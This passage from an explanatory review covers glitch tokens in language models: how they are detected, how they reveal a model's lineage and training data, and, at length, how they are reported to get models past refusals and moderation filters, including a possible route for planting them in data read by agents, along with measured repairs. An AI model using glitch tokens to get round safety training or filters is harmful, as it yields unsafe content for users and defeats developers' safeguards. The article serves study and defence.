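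GlitchProber finds glitch tokens by the differences in the model's internal activity when it processes them. It asks the model to repeat each token in a random tenth of its vocabulary, then trains a classifier to tell the failures from the successes by that activity. It then runs the classifier on the remaining tokens and asks the model to repeat any that the classifier flags.

Across five models, every token GlitchProber reported was a glitch token, but it found only 64.47% of the glitch tokens. The perfect precision is weak evidence about the internal signals, because the final prompt removes any false alarms. The main gain from looking inside the model was speed. GlitchProber took an average of 89 minutes per model on a workstation with two graphics processors, compared with nearly 27 hours for testing every token. The slowest full test took about 60 hours, which is still little computing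 time for a company that trains large models.

Working on the internals has been less successful as a repair. Zhang and colleagues pushed abnormal activity back towards its normal range, which fixed about half of the glitch tokens in their own tests. When Tang and colleagues compared repair methods on newer models, Zhang and colleagues' method fixed 24.63%, a method that edits embeddings fixed 58.39%, and one that adds a small trained component to the model fixed 70.73%. GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% without changing the model's internals and beat the others on all ten models, though Tang and colleagues designed it and adapted the other methods for the comparison.

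### Clues to a model's history

Glitch tokens can also reveal how a developer made a model. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct* (2023), by the pseudonymous researchers janus and jdp, describes an attempt to work out which base model OpenAI had used to make each of its instruction-trained models. janus suspected that the strange replies to glitch tokens depended on the tokens' random starting values. If so, a base model and its descendants should share odd replies that unrelated models don't give.

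janus asked each instruction-trained model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted which token it strongly favoured. The next step was to look up the probability that each of five base models gave to that token after the same prompt.

| Instruction-trained model | Favoured token | Best-matching base model | Probability in that model | Highest probability in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
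| text-ada-001 | "Re" | ada | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | babbage | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | curie | 2.79% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | code-davinci-002 | 32.04% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | code-davinci-002 | 32.74% | 0.06% |

The last three matches are striking, but the first two rest on small differences between tiny probabilities. Two other models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, matched none of the five. Both later davinci models were already known to come from code-davinci-002, so those rows mainly check the method. One commenter praised the work but warned that someone with access to the true answers needs to count such methods' false positives and false negatives.

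jdp hoped to use the same idea against mesa-optimizers. Researchers would record how a small, harmless mesa-optimizer responds to strange input, watch for the same pattern early in the training of larger models, and stop any run that showed it. Another commenter objected that the experiment had probably picked up meaningless differences in starting values, whereas the proposal needs a signal that tracks how a model generalizes. That objection seems right. A shared quirk can show that two models are related without showing what either is trying to do.

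Identifying models has proved the more practical use. *UTF* (2024) describes how a model's owner can train it to give a set reply to chosen under-trained tokens, then test whether a suspected copy gives the same reply. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that different models' internal layers favour. It treats glitch tokens as noise and discards any whose output row is more than five times the median size or less than a fifth of it.

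Lennart Finke used glitch tokens to investigate training data in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025). OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of GPT-5, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss, an open model with the same vocabulary. Finke found that about 936 tokens in gpt-oss had very small embeddings, nearly all of them reserved placeholders or bytes that valid text doesn't contain. The junk tokens that interested Finke, such as Chinese gambling slogans and the names of adult websites, had unusually large embeddings, so a search for small embeddings would have missed them. Finke couldn't fully explain why these embeddings were large.

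Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. The models recognized some, including a phrase that roughly means "watch explicit videos for free", but not others. If a model can translate a token, that token almost certainly appeared in its training data, so Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on phrases from adult websites.

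The phrases may not have come from the websites themselves. Recognized tokens tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they appear in spam and in lists of words for moderators to block. The correlation was moderate, at 0.448, and Finke noted that these phrases might simply be more common everywhere. A commenter also objected that many factors affect embedding size and that the reasoning about weight decay relied on training details OpenAI hasn't disclosed. This weakens the conclusions Finke drew from size alone, but not the translation test, which used the weights only to narrow 200,000 tokens to 50 candidates and took its evidence from the models' answers.

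### Could prompting have done the job?

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, argue that rules about what an embedding should look like will miss tokens that break the pattern. Their program looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token t and measures the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. To avoid testing the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner starts from one token and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats the process. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different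 prompts.

GlitchMiner found an average of 980.1 glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens tested in each of ten models, compared with 885.6 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. Three models account for about four-fifths of the difference, including Llama 2, where GlitchMiner found 532 and the ranking found 186. In Qwen2.5 the simpler ranking found more, 1,893 to 1,839, and in Llama 3.1 it was ahead after 1,000 tokens but behind after 2,000. So the criticism matters much more for some models than for others.

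GlitchMiner searches for uncertain predictions, so it may miss tokens that a model gets wrong with confidence. When janus asked text-davinci-003 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model assigned a probability of 99.84% to the first token of "distribute". That prediction has an entropy close to zero, so the search could miss the most famous glitch token. GlitchMiner also needs the model's weights to compute gradients, and Wu and colleagues leave a version for closed models to future work.

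These tools are not strictly necessary for finding single glitch tokens, as Tang and colleagues' tests of whole vocabularies show. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) highlights an exploration of DeepSeek's 128,000-token vocabulary that did little more than ask the models to repeat a string. The models variously took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have run the same test years earlier, since GPT-2's vocabulary was public, but the embeddings gave Rumbelow and Watkins a reason to try it.

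Combinations of tokens are much harder to test exhaustively than single tokens. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 16 billion ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues' full test of Llama 2 took about 1.2 seconds per token. At that speed, their workstation would need some 600 years to check every pair and tens of millions of years to check every sequence of three.

Among those combinations, the incomplete-character pairs that Jang and colleagues studied often failed even though each token seemed well trained. Tang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem while building GlitchPatch. Every replacement token had passed their tests on its own, but when GlitchPatch did not account for how well adjacent tokens worked together, its success rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%. Neither a scan of single tokens nor a list of odd embeddings would reveal such failures. Jang and colleagues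 found their pairs by working out which tokens depend on a neighbour for their meaning, so understanding the mechanism can narrow an otherwise impossible search.

### Why "distribute"?

An odd embedding explains why a model has trouble with a token, but not why it gives a particular reply. janus was confused by this and guessed that the token's untrained embedding might happen to lie near that of an unrelated concept.

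The probabilities explain part of it. The base model, code-davinci-002, gave about a third of its probability to the first token of "disperse" and about a third to the first token of "distribute". text-davinci-002 answered "disperse" and text-davinci-003 answered "distribute", both with near certainty. Further training apparently made one of the two words a near-certain answer, but that doesn't explain why the base model gave those two words such high probabilities.

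Explaining why the token produces "distribute" would require tracing the numbers that represent the token through each layer to find where that word becomes likely. Outside researchers can't do this for GPT-3 because OpenAI never released its weights. In open models, Zhang and colleagues showed in which layers the disturbance grows, but not how it produces a particular word.

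## Do glitch tokens weaken a model's safeguards?

Some researchers argue that glitch tokens make a model answer requests it normally refuses. That would be a more serious problem than a garbled name or a wrong answer, which is mostly a nuisance.

A model first learns language from a huge, untidy body of text. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of prepared conversations, some of which show it refusing harmful requests. The tokenizer splits those conversations in the standard way, so the refusal training covers only familiar token sequences. A harmful request in unfamiliar tokens may still make sense to the model because of its earlier training, yet fall outside what the refusal training taught.

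To bypass a model's safeguards, a glitch token would have to stop the model from refusing a request without stopping it from understanding the request. It is plausible that the model would still understand, since instruction-trained models coped well with text split into tokens in unusual ways in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, and glitch tokens rarely disrupted the words around them. But a model that can read the harmful words might also recognize them as harmful, so only a test on harmful requests can show whether refusal is easier to disrupt than understanding.

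*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work that got past models' refusals by splitting a request into different tokens without changing its text. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't do this because the provider's tokenizer splits the text for them, but they can type a glitch token as plain text.

A model can also encounter glitch tokens in text that the user didn't write. *Fishing for Magikarp* raises this concern about agents, models that use tools and read outside data such as web pages. Somebody could plant a glitch token in that data, or one could be there by accident. Land and Bartolo didn't test an attack on an agent, but they found faults that could disrupt one. One token seemed to make GPT-4o end its reply. When they asked Mistral's large model to repeat strings, it occasionally produced control tokens, including the marker that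 begins a tool call. Neither fault shows that an attacker could choose what an agent does next.

### The reported attacks

The strongest claims come from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026), which reports that simple uses of glitch tokens readily get past safety mechanisms. The effect carried over between model families and tokenizers, and reached commercial models and the moderation systems that screen text for harmful content. With glitch tokens, models answered an average of 96.36% of harmful requests with content judged unsafe. Editing the tokens' embeddings lowered that rate to 2.87% and maintained the models' overall performance. Tang and Qi also led the later work on GlitchPatch, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

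The transfer between tokenizers broadens the risk, but it also makes tokenization a less complete explanation. A different tokenizer will often split a glitch token's string into familiar pieces. If the string still weakens refusals in that model, the badly trained embedding in the first model can't be the reason. Some junk strings are tokens in several vocabularies, which could account for part of the transfer. The rest may come from the strangeness of the string or the wording of the requests.

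The repair, called GlitchEdit, requires no training and replaces a glitch token's row in the embedding table with a blend of that row and the rows of nearby normal tokens. For the later comparison with GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried blends with one to ten neighbours and varied the strength of the mix from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They kept the new row if the token then behaved properly, and otherwise kept the old one.

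With the blend, the rest of the model receives numbers more like those it handled in training. The blend may still give the token the wrong meaning, because the neighbours of an untrained row may have nothing to do with the string. In a model that uses one table for both input and output, the blend may also change how likely the model is to produce the token.

### The same text in different tokens

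The GlitchPatch paper has a test that is easier to interpret. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. They used GPT-5.6-Terra, another language model, to judge whether the replies were unsafe. They then repeated the test with GlitchPatch and with three methods that work inside the model.

Two of those methods, GlitchEdit and GlitchProber, have already come up. The third, *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), adds small trained branches to the model's later layers. The branches make up less than 0.1% of the model's size and switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token. The table's last column shows the share of glitch tokens that each method fixed on the repetition, spelling and counting tasks, averaged over the same three models.

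| Repair | Unsafe outputs, Mistral-7B | Unsafe outputs, Qwen3.8-27B | Unsafe outputs, Llama-3.1-70B | Mean | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 23.4% | – |
| GlitchProber | 28.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% |
| GlitchCleaner | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% | 73.3% |
| GlitchEdit | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 59.5% |
| GlitchPatch | 9.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 86.7% |

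GlitchPatch changed only the tokens of each request, not the text, and the unsafe-output rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. This is good evidence that tokenization contributed to the failures. With 1,000 requests per model, the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The appendix doesn't show how much risk glitch tokens add, because it gives no rate for the same requests without them. Mistral-7B, for example, may have the highest rate because glitch tokens affect it most, or because it refuses less often in general.

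The table allows a rough estimate of the unsafe rate after a successful repair. GlitchPatch left about 13% of the glitch tokens unfixed. If requests with those tokens stayed unsafe at the original rate, they would account for about half of the remaining 6.1%, and the rate for successfully repaired requests would be about 3%. This isn't the rate for a plain request, since the repaired requests still contain an odd string.

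Surprisingly, GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as many unsafe outputs, so teaching a model to repeat or spell a token evidently doesn't restore its refusals to the same degree. One possible reason is that GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch correct what enters the model, while GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber intervene in later layers, when the disturbance may already have affected how the model treats the request. Another possible reason is that Fan and colleagues trained their branches on questions such as repeating a string, which don't train a model to refuse.

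### Why one study found 96% and the other 23%

The GlitchPatch paper describes its 23.4% rate as reproducing earlier findings and doesn't discuss why the earlier rate was four times higher. The difference most likely comes from the choice of tokens, though the evidence for this is indirect.

Tang and colleagues drew the tokens for the GlitchPatch test at random from all those that met their broad definition. Some of these tokens qualify only because the model miscounts their characters, and there is little reason to expect them to disrupt a refusal.

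But the mild cases in the list can't explain the whole gap. Even if every unsafe output came from a token that the model couldn't repeat, the unsafe-output rate for those tokens would average about 43%, because they make up between 49% and 63% of the lists for the three models. That is still less than half of 96.36%. The rest of the gap would require the earlier study to have had much more potent tokens, a more effective way of using them, or more vulnerable models.

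GlitchEdit's results also suggest a selection effect. It reduced unsafe outputs by 62% in the GlitchPatch test, close to the 60% of glitch tokens it fixed. In the USENIX paper it reduced them by 97%, which would be hard to achieve if two-fifths of the tokens had stayed broken. The USENIX figures therefore seem to come from tokens that were unusually harmful and unusually easy to repair. Differences between the models, or in how the researchers tuned the edit, could also explain the gap.

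The length of the replies may also have affected the results. The GlitchPatch test cut off each reply after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, so a model that began with a warning and gave harmful details later would have passed. But 50 words are seldom enough for complete instructions, so a reply could count as unsafe without being very useful.

Glitch tokens complicate the judging because they tend to produce garbled text, and a garbled reply about a dangerous subject is different from working advice. The GlitchPatch appendix reports a single category of unsafe output, with no separate count of incoherent or unusably vague replies. GPT-5.6-Terra's labels matched those of two human annotators on 93 of 100 randomly chosen outputs, but the annotators were checking the same broad label.

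The judge's 93% agreement with humans is also weaker evidence of its accuracy because most replies are safe. If the 100 outputs came evenly from the five set-ups in the table, a judge that called everything safe would have agreed with the humans about 85% of the time. Judging errors probably don't explain the fall from 23.4% to 6.1%, since the same judge scored both, but they make the lower figure uncertain.

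So 23.4% is the better guide to what a random glitch token does, and 96.36% may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve by searching for effective ones. Neither figure measures the share of harmful requests for which a model gave usable help.

### Would the defences work in a deployed system?

GlitchPatch would require little computing from a provider. Building its table of replacements took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, and using the table slowed replies by less than 0.1% on average. However, each table fits only a single model version, so the provider would have to rebuild it after every round of further training.

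The table also omits any token that the initial tests didn't flag, and 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no usable alternative spelling. Across the three models in the safety test, between 1,157 and 3,681 glitch tokens remained unfixed. Many of these are probably harmless, but an attacker can keep trying tokens until one works, so an average over random tokens is the wrong measure of protection.

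Land and Bartolo suggest sanitization, removing or blocking troublesome input before it reaches the model. This is practical for the narrow class of under-trained tokens, because they rarely occur in ordinary text. Blocking every token on the broad list would be much more disruptive, because some appear in ordinary programming questions. Neither would include the pairs of well-trained tokens that Jang and colleagues found to fail only in combination.

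In the USENIX paper, the attacks also transferred to separate moderation systems, even though such systems can use a different tokenizer and don't have to answer the request. This is a reason not to rely on a moderation system alone.

Changing the training might protect a model more generally. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on word puzzles, such as finding letters within words. When the fine-tuning text was split into tokens normally and the test text was split randomly, accuracy fell by 29.8%. Varying the splits during fine-tuning prevented most of this loss, without reducing accuracy on normally split text or slowing the model down when it runs. Varying them during pretraining but not fine-tuning gave only mild protection.

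If the argument about refusals is right, developers could use the same method in safety training, teaching a model to refuse the same request when it is split into tokens in many different ways. However, Steger and colleagues measured correct answers to puzzles, not refusals. Splitting text randomly would also train the model on some leftover fragments, such as " TheNitrome", that the tokenizer normally skips, but it would not help with strings that never appear in the training text.

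The surest way to deal with under-trained tokens is to avoid creating them. *Fishing for Magikarp* recommends building the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data, then checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the full training run. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* also calls for routine anomaly checks as part of an auditable process. These measures would help future models but not those already in use.

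### What the providers have done

Tang and colleagues reported the USENIX paper's findings to nine leading providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. None is known to have replied publicly. That could mean they fixed the problem quietly, consider it minor, or haven't acted.

Such uncertainty is common, according to Adam Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several major developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI finds that companies listen to reports of harmful outputs but dispute how serious those outputs are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

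Ordinary tokenizer faults seem easier to resolve. When Land and Bartolo reported that Google's Gemma tokenizer was wrongly splitting some tokens for HTML tags, the Gemma team released a fix.
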